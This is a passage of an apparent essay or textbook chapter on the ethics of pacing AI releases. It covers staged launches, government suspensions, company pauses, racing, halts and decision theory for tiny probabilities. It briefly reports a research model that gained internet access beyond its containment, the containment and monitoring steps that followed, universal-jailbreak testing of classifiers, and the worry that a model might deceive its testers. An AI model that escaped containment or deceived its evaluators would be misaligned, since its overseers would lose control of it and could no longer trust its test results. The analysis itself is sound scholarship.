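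Anthropic staged the release by topic as well as by user. Nearly everyone could use most of the model immediately, but the company withheld the abilities that worried it most. It accepted that the classifiers would block many harmless requests, because this let it release the model sooner.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours before the launch looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. They did not find one, although the AI Security Institute made some progress in a short test. Anthropic warned that preventing such techniques completely was probably impossible. Someone who maximizes expected value could justify release on these results if the remaining danger was small and the company could respond quickly. A precautionary regulator might accept the same evidence or ask for more time with independent testers. Someone following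 maximin would reject the release because the safeguards could fail.

The US government soon reached a different conclusion from Anthropic's. On June 12 it ordered that foreign nationals be barred from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product. The company wrote that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier model releases.

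Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models could identify the same flaws and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

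Both sides had accepted that officials should be able to stop an unsafe release, but they disagreed about what evidence should trigger a stop. Invented numbers show how much the type of evidence matters. Suppose the initial chance that Fable 5 is dangerous is 1%, and testers are 95% likely to find a narrow jailbreak in a safe model and certain to find one in a dangerous model. Finding one raises the chance of danger only to about 1.05%. If testers had a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a safe model and a 50% chance in a dangerous one, finding one would raise the chance of danger to about 9%. With the payoffs in the release example, that would be enough to switch from staged release to holding.

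The government had reason to act before it knew which kind of jailbreak it faced. A suspension of less than three weeks is a modest loss if it might prevent a serious attack, and it gave people time to examine the evidence. There was much less reason to continue it once weaker models had reproduced the results. But most of the public details come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its products back on sale. It reports that government researchers also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

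Fable 5 also shows why a staged release is poor evidence of good character. Anthropic planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks, then remove it and restore it later. The company's stated reasons, uncertain demand and limited computing capacity, were unrelated to safety.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI has also stopped work in response to new evidence, though mostly before any public release. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to a limited group of its staff. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the findings to build new tests. The option value argument for staged release depends on early stages being able to change later decisions, as this one did.

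In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller runs produced evidence about the models' behavior. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule for training and evaluation, under which monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue.

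OpenAI later took a shorter but broader pause, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described this in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. When the pause began, OpenAI knew its containment had failed in one case and had reason to check whether other runs had the same weakness.

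The expected-value case for a short pause was strong. If a year's delay would reduce the benefit of a safe system by 20 units, an eleven-day delay would reduce it by about 0.6 units. If a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, the pause is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of one by at least 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000. After a breach of containment, a reduction of that size is easy to believe, provided that engineers use the time to repair the fault.

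A precautionary rule would also have supported the pause, because the breach was evidence of a threat and the remedy was temporary. Virtue ethics would have supported it too, because stopping showed some humility about the containment and a willingness to lose time to rivals. So would maximin in this case, as long as the company's models could do no harm while switched off.

The pause does not establish whether OpenAI acted from those virtues. OpenAI may have feared for public safety, or it may have feared lawsuits, new regulations or the loss of customers. Any of these motives could have led it to pause on the same day and publish the same explanation. Repeated decisions to stop when stopping is expensive would be better evidence of character, especially if outsiders could confirm them.

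The approaches would have disagreed again on October 1, when OpenAI resumed work. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a run's output within 35 seconds of an order. It has also begun to require safety cases. Someone who maximizes expected value could accept a restart once further repairs would reduce the danger too little to justify the delay. A precautionary regulator might want outside engineers to inspect the repairs first, and a virtue ethicist might ask whether the people exposed to the danger had any way to object. Maximin would rule out the restart as long as the new containment had any chance of failing catastrophically.

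## Where the approaches disagree on the pace of release

An eleven-day pause is easy to defend because it does little harm and the company can end it once the repairs are done. The approaches disagree more when a decision has enormous consequences or is hard to reverse, when a rival will not wait, or when people will die during the delay.

### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery corrects the common mistake of treating waiting as safe when a small daily risk of death adds up. He also writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." That is true of every person now alive, but humanity continues as some people die and others are born. The comparison works only for someone who gives humanity's survival no value beyond the lives of its present members.

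One of Bostrom's readers objected that the paper's comparison with surgery ignores the patient's own preferences, as if a utilitarian planner could schedule the operation. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever decides. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but nobody has a way to get consent from eight billion people as a hospital gets it from a patient.

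Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers what the equivalent of medical consent might be for AI. In medicine, any patient can refuse. If everyone on Earth could refuse a new technology, one objector could stop any large project, but any weaker rule exposes some people to risk against their will. Häggström concludes that the medical standard does not fit and asks for democratic consent instead. Democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well.

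People of different ages also have different interests. Suppose a successful AI launch would give everyone 20 extra years. An 80-year-old with eight years left gains life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below 71%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25%. At a risk of 40%, the launch is a good bet for the older person and a bad one for the younger, who cannot opt out. The conflict nearly disappears if a successful launch would let everyone live 1,400 years, because both people then gain at any risk below about 95%.

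Some of Bostrom's readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If there is a 10% chance that people would spend 1,400 years in lives as bad as ordinary lives are good, the highest acceptable risk of death falls from 97% to about 77%.

### Killing 97% of people

Another reader objected that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing horrifying. The reader argued that anyone who rejects it should also reject the gamble, which should seem even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants and extinction would prevent any.

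Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He said that later versions of the model include more of what matters. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers matched. A lottery would also leave a few people with very long lives and everyone else dead, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

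The point about what the model shows is correct, but the objection also applies to smaller risks. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%, and the matching deal would kill about a third of humanity.

The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is much weaker if the deaths are a side effect. Few people would approve of a launch that was certain to kill a random third of humanity, even if nobody wanted them dead. Someone who prefers the gamble for the sake of equality must think it better for everyone to die than for some to survive. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who values humanity's survival even slightly. Someone who counts only the years that existing people live can consistently accept both deals, but few people will share that view.

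### The Trinity test and GPT-4

Häggström compares the rapid release of advanced AI to a taxi ride. A drawbridge is opening, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Advanced AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, so the comparison does not settle how fast to release it. But AI could also kill far more people, nobody knows the probability, and the people at risk, unlike the passenger, have not been asked.

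The Manhattan Project took a risk of this kind with the Trinity test in July 1945, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon. Beforehand, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and thought it very unlikely. A report on the question nevertheless ended by calling further work "highly desirable." Häggström finds OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 eerily similar. It concluded that the model, which OpenAI released, was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks."

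The parallel is imperfect. The physicists' report is dated 1946, after the test, so the people who decided to go ahead had not read that sentence. The physicists could also calculate whether a runaway reaction was possible, whereas OpenAI had no comparable theory of what GPT-4 might do. That difference makes the AI case look worse. However, a company can release a model gradually and switch it off, which is impossible with a bomb. Nothing terrible happened in either case, but that does not show that either decision was reasonable.

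Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It means the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give a figure for himself, but he thinks the current risk is in double digits and far too high. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

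He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he doubts that current tests can show this. If a model might deceive its testers, a test is reliable only if the model is not deceiving them, which is part of what the test should establish.

The disagreement about this gamble could narrow with better evidence on whether AI can greatly extend life, how fast safety research reduces the danger, and whether ordinary medicine could deliver similar gains. But evidence cannot settle whether a launch needs the public's consent, or how much humanity's survival matters to people who will not live to see its future.

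### When a rival will build it anyway

A developer that would never choose the gamble for its own sake may still think it has to, because somebody less careful will otherwise launch first. This argument sometimes succeeds in an expected-value calculation. Suppose the developer's system has a 5% chance of being dangerous and the rival's has a 10% chance. Suppose also that whichever company launches first makes the other's launch pointless. With the payoffs for immediate release in the release example, the two choices are worth:

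- Launch: 100 − 10,100 × 0.05 = −405
- Hold: *k* × (100 − 10,100 × 0.10) = −910*k*

Here *k* is the chance that the rival launches if the developer holds. Launching is the lesser evil when *k* is above about 45%.

The result depends on the rival's system being more dangerous. If both systems have a 5% chance of being dangerous, launching is never better than holding, and the two are equal only if the rival is certain to launch. Maximin doesn't favor either choice in that case, since both have the same worst outcome.

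To reduce the risk, going first must also stop the rival from launching. If the rival launches anyway, the developer's launch raises the chance that at least one system is dangerous from 10% to 14.5%. The developer might reply that staying in business lets it do safety research that others can use. That research would have to cut the rival's risk from 10% to about 5.3% to offset the danger of the developer's own system. This is a serious problem for ordinary commercial releases, which seldom persuade competitors to stop.

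Even when the argument succeeds, it does not justify skipping tests. A staged release is worth −14.5, compared with −405 for an immediate launch, if there is time for it before the rival is ready.

### How restraint changes what rivals do

So far, *k*, the probability that the rival launches, has been fixed, but a developer's own choice can change it. Launching first is better if the rival has a 90% chance of launching, but if holding would lower that chance to 40%, then holding is better, with an expected value of −364.

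*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument about countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, and a country races if it acts mainly to get AGI first. Supporters of racing think the winner could dominate the world, so they see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer neither racing to both racing. The table gives one country's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them.

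| | Other country refrains | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

They lower the payoff when both countries race because haste increases several dangers, including loss of control over AI and a preventive war. They lower the payoff for racing alone because a lead may not bring domination. The other country could steal the winning model, sabotage the project or bomb its data centers.

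Only the order of these numbers is supposed to matter, and on that basis racing is still never worse than refraining if the other country's choice is fixed. The case against racing therefore depends on restraint making the other country less likely to race. If the numbers are taken literally and the other country is 90% likely to race when yours does, refraining is better only if it lowers that chance below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about an opponent who is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic and wrote in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, a judgment that may no longer hold.

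Fear of catastrophe may do little to restrain a competitor in an AI race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster that would hit winner and loser alike cancels out when each side decides whether to move first, leaving only the difference between winning and losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot accept losing might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

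*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to this worry. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the faster, unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that a developer should be most suspicious of the rival argument when the developer is behind.

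A rule that binds every company would remove much of the pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares racing with a common rule in a mathematical model. In the model, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8% under one starting estimate and from 25% to 3.8% under another. Both starting estimates come from forecasters' judgments, and the model's other settings are fitted to them, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction.

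### Whether a virtuous developer may accept the argument

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It released a new version of the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main reason for the changes was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused alone, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

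Anthropic gave up a commitment not to proceed when proceeding would be dangerous, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats this as a matter of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. A prudent person revises a bad promise, but a company that drops its promise before the feared situation arises gives its rivals less reason to hold back, which may help bring that situation about.

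Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely reasons AI companies keep going, and insists that explaining their behavior does not excuse it. He also recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each company's founders can believe that the world is safer if their company wins, although they cannot all be right.

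This should make a humble developer doubt its own figures. Suppose it thinks either its system or its rival's has a 5% risk and the other has 10%, but admits its own has only an even chance of being the safer one. Each launch then has an expected risk of 7.5%, so the argument for going first no longer holds.

A virtue ethicist might still accept the argument in rare cases. The developer would need good evidence that the rival was about to launch something worse and that going first would prevent it. The developer would also have to take every precaution the remaining time allowed and press for a rule that would make its own launch unnecessary. A company that lobbied against such a rule while claiming that others left it no choice would show that it wanted to race.

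In *Principles for the AGI Race*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders recommends involving people without a conflict of interest, because those who have spent years building a system and making it safe may struggle to think critically about its dangers. He also says nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. A rival's bad reputation is hardly such evidence. Outside experts who could inspect both systems might provide it, and their findings would do more to settle the dispute than arguments about principles.

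### An indefinite halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom describes the proposal as a treaty with no end date that would also cover the computing infrastructure for such systems and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity.

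Someone who believes this can support a ban without maximin or the precautionary principle. A launch with a 99% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years of life offers an average of 14 years, compared with 40 for never launching. Launching is therefore the worse choice even under Bostrom's model, which counts only people now alive and justifies high risks in many cases.

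How long the ban should last depends on whether the risk falls. For a starting risk of 99%, Bostrom's basic timing formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never launch | Not applicable |
| 1% | 36 years | 69% |
| 10% | 16 years | 19% |

A high estimated probability of doom is enough to justify stopping AI development now, but justifying a permanent stop also requires believing that safety research will not work. Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to believe this. According to Bostrom, they favor building superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition.

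Other supporters of an indefinite halt think even a 10% risk of extinction is intolerable. They need another premise, because at 10% launching immediately is best under the same formula unless safety research removes about a fifth of the risk each year. They could count future generations, insist on consent or adopt a rule such as maximin. Many disputes about a ban are really about whether the risk is closer to 10% or 99%, and testing how well safety methods work on stronger models could help settle them.

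Counting future generations supports a long halt but not a permanent one. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanently and drastically limiting humanity's potential. If giving up superintelligence forever would do that, a ban with a 5% chance of becoming permanent is justified only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than five percentage points. Someone who thinks people could have a wonderful future without superintelligence will reject this calculation.

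Bostrom describes how a ban could become permanent by accident. Officials could extend it at each review, like someone who means to swim but keeps putting it off at the edge of cold water, especially if the people in charge were never very old or very ill. By the time today's officials had grown old, younger ones with their own reasons to wait would have replaced them. Bostrom also fears that the machinery for enforcing a worldwide ban could push governments toward totalitarianism.

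A halt may also become harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreed pause between a leader and a follower. When the pause begins, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After two years in which both sides comply, it would need less than six months. In the main version of the model, the latest review date the agreement can support is about 19 months after the start, or a little over two years if the two sides match each other's safety research.

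Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict computing infrastructure as well as AI models, which addresses part of this problem but requires more intrusive enforcement. Some writers would instead rely on threats to sabotage any country's project to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow development only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centers unnecessary. If projects became hard to sabotage through cyberattacks, countries might have to threaten missile strikes instead, which could lead to nuclear war.

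A regulator who puts the burden of proof on developers can support a halt without believing that doom is 99% likely, as long as developers can end the halt by meeting a stated standard. A virtue ethicist would want similar conditions and regular reviews. Without them, a halt may reflect the blind pessimism that Vallor considers a vice.

### People who cannot wait

Delaying a launch by a year can help some people and harm others. Suppose launching an AI system today has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and launching it a year from now would have an 18% risk. A patient with a 40% chance of dying within the year has an 80% chance of surviving a launch today, but only a 49% chance of living through the year and then surviving the launch. For a healthy 20-year-old, waiting raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 82%.

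Some people think the old have weaker claims because they have already had a full life. Bostrom considers this "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little. He concedes that it would make much longer delays reasonable, but rejects it because old age is often hard for reasons that AI medicine might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or older, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people can value their remaining time highly, but not that they would risk that time, and everyone else's, on a launch.

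Sunstein's objection to strong precautionary rules also applies to deaths from delay. If a system could prevent a tenth of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, withholding it for 59 days would result in a million deaths, which meets Saeri and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophe. A rule against any action that might cause a million deaths could forbid both the launch and the delay. A rule aimed only at preventing extinction avoids this contradiction, but it ignores the deaths from delay unless it also requires weighing the harms of precaution.

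Refusing to release a system can be cowardly, as when a developer withholds a well-tested diagnostic tool from patients for fear of bad headlines. But a developer who gives up profit and fame because its system has a 5% chance of killing everyone is not a coward, since the fear is for other people and in proportion to the danger. Launching the system would not be brave either. A dying patient can bravely try an unproven drug that endangers nobody else, but the developer would be risking everyone's lives without their consent.

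Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, more than money does. Amodei ends an essay on AI's dangers by saying that he has seen "enough courage and nobility to believe that we can win." Häggström commends his openness about the risks but thinks this ending shows that Amodei sees himself as a hero and might launch superintelligence without asking anyone. That is a guess about Amodei's character, and the passage praises humanity in general. Still, being brave enough to face a danger does not entitle someone to expose others to it.

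Anyone who asks patients to wait also has a duty to look for other ways to help them. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people's bodies until doctors can revive them, would make longer delays better for people now alive. A developer could also release narrower medical tools while withholding its most dangerous system. A developer that stopped without trying to help these patients would be avoiding a hard problem.

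This disagreement is easier to settle for a single model than for AI as a whole, because doctors can estimate how much that model would help patients in the next few months. If it would save 1,000 lives a month, delaying its release by three months would lead to 3,000 more deaths. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 2.7 million.

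### The four cases compared

The table gives each approach's usual answer in the four cases. Expected value has two rows because its answers depend heavily on whether future people count.

| Approach | Gamble on superintelligence | Less careful rival | Indefinite halt | People who cannot wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, existing people only | Accept even a high risk if lives would become much longer | Launch first if that prevents a likely and more dangerous launch | Only if the risk is very high and hardly falls | Their deaths can justify an earlier launch |
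| Expected value, future people included | Wait while the risk can still fall | Apply the same test, with far more at stake | A long halt, but probably not a permanent one | Their deaths count but seldom decide the matter |
| Maximin | Refuse | No preference if every choice has the same worst outcome | Support it, unless halting could end as badly | Wait |
| Precautionary principle | Refuse until developers show that the risk is low enough | Depends on whether the rival's danger counts as a harm of holding | Support it until developers meet the standard of proof | Wait, unless the delay would itself cause a catastrophe |
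| Virtue ethics | Refuse without broad consent and very good reasons | Launch only in rare cases, with strong evidence and support for a common rule | Support it if it has reviews and conditions for ending | Waiting can be brave, but those who impose it should look for other ways to help |

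## Tiny probabilities of catastrophe

Anyone who gives future generations full weight and maximizes expected value will accept a ten-year pause in AI development to lower existential risk by one in 100 million. Many people suspect that a method with such results gives tiny probabilities too much influence. Philosophers often introduce the problem with a story about a robbery.

### Pascal's mugging

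In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for the ten livres in the wallet. Pascal values the money at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected value of the promise is therefore 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. Pascal maximizes expected value and sees no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

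In an earlier version by Yudkowsky, who named the problem, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays five dollars, as the EA Forum describes. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, gives a version without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organization is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says that the brewery that makes a certain ale is also working on vaccines but needs another £2 to keep its electricity on, and asks Pascal's descendant to buy a pint. With humanity's future at stake, even a minute chance that the story is true seems to justify the price of a drink. By the same reasoning, Pascal's descendant would have to spend every waking moment working out which action was least likely to doom humanity.

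Pascal gives a sensible reply earlier in Bostrom's dialogue. He sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would come back the next day with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would come back with 20,000. If a promise becomes less believable as fast as it grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This is a good reason to keep the wallet, but it depends on doubts about the mugger, and the problem returns when the probabilities are known.

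### Ten thousand good deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) replaces the mugger with a devil who keeps his word. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you a 99.9% chance of ten years and otherwise nothing. Each time you accept, he offers another swap, which again multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999.

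| Swaps accepted | Years of life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹'⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |

Every swap looks too good to refuse, because you get ten times as much life for a slightly lower chance of surviving tonight. But if you accept all 10,000, you give up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die tonight.

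The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any good that you are sure to get.
2. Suppose that a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it.
3. The devil can then keep offering swaps that are improvements. A finite number of slight falls will bring the chance down from certainty to any level above zero, however low.
4. If A is better than B whenever A is better than something that is itself better than B, the last ticket is better than the first.

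Someone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject the second step or the fourth. Every theory that ranks risky prospects must therefore have at least one of these properties:

- **Reckless:** For any sure good and any chance above zero, some prize is large enough that the chance of it is better than the sure good.
- **Timid:** In some cases, one may refuse a slight increase in risk however large the prize becomes.
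- **Non-transitive:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

"Reckless" and "timid" describe theories here, not people. The proof does not assume that anyone calculates expected values.

Timidity may not seem so bad when only your own lifespan is at stake, since 10¹⁰⁰ years might be enough for anyone. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Francis considers a version in which each ticket saves ten times as many lives as the one before. The expected number of lives saved then rises almost tenfold with each swap, and stopping is much harder to justify.

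### The same argument for losses

The argument also applies to losses, which matters for AI because decisions about it often involve accepting a fairly certain loss, such as months of delay, to avoid a small chance of a much larger one. A 99.9% chance that ten people die seems worse than the certain death of one person, a slightly lower chance that 100 people die seems worse still, and so on. After 10,000 steps, there is a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginable number of deaths. If "worse than" is transitive, this last prospect is worse than the certain death of one person. The same reasoning works starting from a million certain deaths.

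A theory is reckless about losses if it implies that a sure loss, however large, is always better than a tiny chance of some sufficiently larger one. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls this view Negative Fanaticism. A theory is timid about losses if, at some point, a slight fall in the chance of a loss makes up for any increase in its size. Russell notes that treating gains and losses alike is natural but not logically required.

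Beckstead and Thomas think timidity about losses is especially hard to defend. Each extra year of happiness might matter less than the last, but extra years of suffering do not seem to become less bad. Someone who is timid about losses will also, when things are already terrible, risk a vastly worse outcome for a slightly better chance of avoiding harm.

Suppose *p* is one in a billion in the release example. If the catastrophe is 10,000 units, immediate release clearly maximizes expected value. If it is worse than 450 billion units, holding has a higher expected value than even staged release. The developer then gives up 90 units of almost certain benefit to avoid a 1 in 5 billion chance of disaster. Anyone who is reckless about losses must agree that some loss is large enough to justify this.

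### Expected value with and without a ceiling

Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize is then better than a sure good whenever the prize is more than a million times as valuable. Utilitarianism usually has no such limit, because it counts saving twice as many lives as twice as good.

One result is an obsession with infinite rewards. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that has reached the limits of technology and is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. It can build a utopia or spend its resources searching for a way to get infinite value. Reckless decision-makers would probably keep searching forever, even as they became more certain that they would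 fail.

Recklessness causes trouble even if every prize is finite. In the St. Petersburg gamble, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if heads comes up on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A person who goes by expected value would prefer the gamble to any prize they could win from it, so they would give up whatever they won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a version of this problem or has to give up another very plausible principle. They also allow that recklessness may be less absurd than it looks, since people have poor intuitions about very large numbers.

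Expected utility avoids recklessness if the utility scale has a ceiling and a floor. Ordinary risk aversion is not enough. Jones's model is still reckless when γ is 1, because well-being can then grow without limit. When γ is 2, the ceiling on well-being makes the model timid about wealth, which many people will find sensible. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that standard versions of the axioms behind expected utility require a bounded scale anyway.

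But a ceiling on utility leads to strange choices elsewhere. Suppose ten billion years of happy life takes you almost to the ceiling, and you can choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives you ten billion happy years if the coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that you would have to choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery, because the additional happy years would add almost nothing to your utility.

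Timid theories also face a problem about lives saved. In one example, a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it would save 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, except that one time in 100 it will malfunction and save only 999. The engineer makes 1,000 such offers in total, each time multiplying the number saved by ten and lowering the number saved in a malfunction by one. In the end the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions, and the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory that refuses this overall trade has to reject at least one of the steps, although each seems clearly good.

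Beckstead and Thomas also object that timidity makes decisions depend on events nobody can influence. If the value of the whole world has a ceiling, saving a million people here might be almost worthless when enough people are already flourishing in a distant galaxy. Russell shows that if only the number of happy lives matters, nobody can both always ignore distant events and always prefer a lottery with better chances of good outcomes, so some strange dependence on distant places is hard to avoid on any view. A narrower form of the objection, covering lotteries with a limited number of outcomes, may still succeed.

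A developer who is unsure which theory is right might give each some weight, but Beckstead and Thomas show that this can lead back to recklessness. If the developer treats doubts about value like doubts about facts, and follows the theories whenever they all agree, the developer's own scale of value will be a weighted sum of theirs. One theory without limits makes the sum unlimited, so even 1% confidence in a reckless theory produces reckless preferences. The developer could avoid this by following the theory that seems most likely to be true, but would then ignore all the others.

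### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the early 18th century that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The Comte de Buffon proposed a negligibility threshold, a probability below which a possible outcome is ignored, of 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people did not worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that will not happen. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people may ignore small probabilities but do not have to.

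Monton's threshold is just high enough to rule out paying Bostrom's mugger. But any threshold leads to odd choices about probabilities close to it. Suppose someone ignores every chance below 1%, a high threshold that keeps the numbers simple. They would pay almost $10,000 to raise their chance of winning $1 million from 0.9999% to 1%, although the increase adds only $1 to their expected winnings.

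It is also unclear what counts as one outcome. A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century is far above Buffon's threshold, but it averages about 1 in 3.7 million per day. Someone who treated a catastrophe on each date as a separate outcome could ignore them all.

A better version of the idea is to rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends, so it no longer matters how finely people divide the outcomes. Kosonen observes that under this version, people might still have to consider human extinction even if it were extremely unlikely. Extinction is not at the extreme end if there is a substantial chance of something even worse, such as a future full of suffering.

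### Money pumps

A more serious objection to thresholds is that other people can exploit them. A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave a person worse off than refusing them all. Kosonen describes several in a chapter of the thesis and returns to the subject in *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024). The following example uses invented numbers to show how the main one works.

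Suppose again that a person ignores chances below 1%. They would rather have a 2% chance of $1 million, worth $20,000 on average, than a sure $10,000. They own a ticket that pays $10,000 if a wheel stops on red, which happens 40% of the time.

1. A trader announces that if the wheel stops on red, the person may swap the $10,000 for a 2% chance of $1 million. The person knows that they would accept.
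2. Keeping the ticket therefore leads to a 0.8% chance of $1 million, since 40% of 2% is 0.8%. This is below the threshold, so the person treats the ticket as worthless.
3. For $100, the trader will replace the ticket with one that pays the same $10,000 on red but rules out the later swap. The person pays, because a 40% chance of $10,000 is worth much more than $100.

The person has paid $100 for a chance they could have kept for free by refusing both offers. They lose the money because they break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that anything two gambles have in common must not affect the choice between them. Adding the same 60% chance of nothing to both gambles reverses the person's preference.

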